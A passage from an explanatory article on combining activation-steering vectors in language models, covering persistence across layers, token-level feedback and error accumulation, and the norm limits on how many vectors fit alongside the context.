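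Some steering effects do persist through later layers. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered at layer 16 and measured how far the model's features were from a target distribution. The steering strength that brought them closest was similar whether measured at layer 16, 20, 24, 28 or 31, so the intervention kept roughly the same form through the later layers. In one sample from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, steering Gemma-2-9B toward both poverty and femininity at layer 2 produced text about a person who "was homeless. She told me she had nowhere to go".

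The steering vector may have to stay in the residual stream for many layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it later, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, this removed the effect on the task unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 18 to 25. Before that point, the layers had apparently not computed anything from the vector that could sustain the behavior without it.

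The test may exaggerate this dependence. If intermediate layers had already canceled half of the vector, subtracting all of it would leave minus half of the vector, which would push against the task. Still, the test suggests that two added vectors can interfere with each other over many layers before the model has finished using either.

### Feedback through the generated text

A small interaction at one token can lead to a different answer, because each generated token becomes input for the next. Picking the most likely token is another threshold. Suppose an English word leads its German equivalent by 1 in logits, and each of two vectors reduces the lead by 0.8. Neither vector alone changes the word, but both together do. If the German word then leads to more German, that is also part of the interaction.

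Feedback can also preserve additivity. Let $d_t$ be some deviation in the text at token $t$, such as its level of formality, and suppose

$$d_{t+1} = \lambda d_t + s$$

where $s$ is the push from steering and $\lambda$ is the fraction that carries over. The deviation settles at $s/(1-\lambda)$, which is ten times the push if $\lambda$ is 0.9. Because the rule is linear, it amplifies the effect of each vector and any interaction between them by the same factor. Additivity suffers when feedback depends on the size of the deviation, or when a word either appears or doesn't.

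Errors also accumulate over tokens, so a small interaction between vectors can matter a lot in a long answer. In a hypothetical case, each vector alone has a 1 percent chance per token of derailing the text. About 37 percent of 100-token answers then stay on track with one vector, and 13 percent do with both if the risks simply add. If an interaction raises the combined risk from 2 to 4 percent per token, fewer than 2 percent stay on track.

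It is less clear how much of the push itself carries over from one token to the next. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* found a similar response at the following token, but its measure covered a four-token window that still included the steered token. The study therefore recommends repeating the intervention at every step, which maintains the behavior but also repeats any harmful interaction at every token.

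### What must hold for a sum to survive

For short vectors, we can state the requirement exactly. Once $a$ is present, the effect of $b$ is approximately

$$\nabla g\cdot b + a^\top Hb$$

so $a^\top Hb$ has to be small compared with $\nabla g\cdot b$. If $b$ alone adds 3 to the log-odds and the interaction is −0.3, then $b$ keeps 90 percent of its effect. The same has to be true of $a$ and its own behavior. For longer vectors, the combined push also mustn't cross thresholds that neither vector crosses alone, unless the model needs to cross them to show both behaviors.

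The steering vectors must also preserve enough of the context. In the normalization example, keeping the context's share at 0.9 or more limits the length of their sum to 48 percent of the context's length. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length can then each be 34 percent as long as the context, and four can each be 24 percent. The 0.9 threshold is arbitrary, but for any threshold, the maximum length of each vector is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of vectors.

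Each vector also has to be long enough that later layers don't absorb it, and that minimum doesn't shrink as we add behaviors. If every behavior needed a vector at least 20 percent as long as the context, at most five perpendicular vectors would fit under the limit. Vectors with positive overlap would reach the limit sooner, because their sum is longer.
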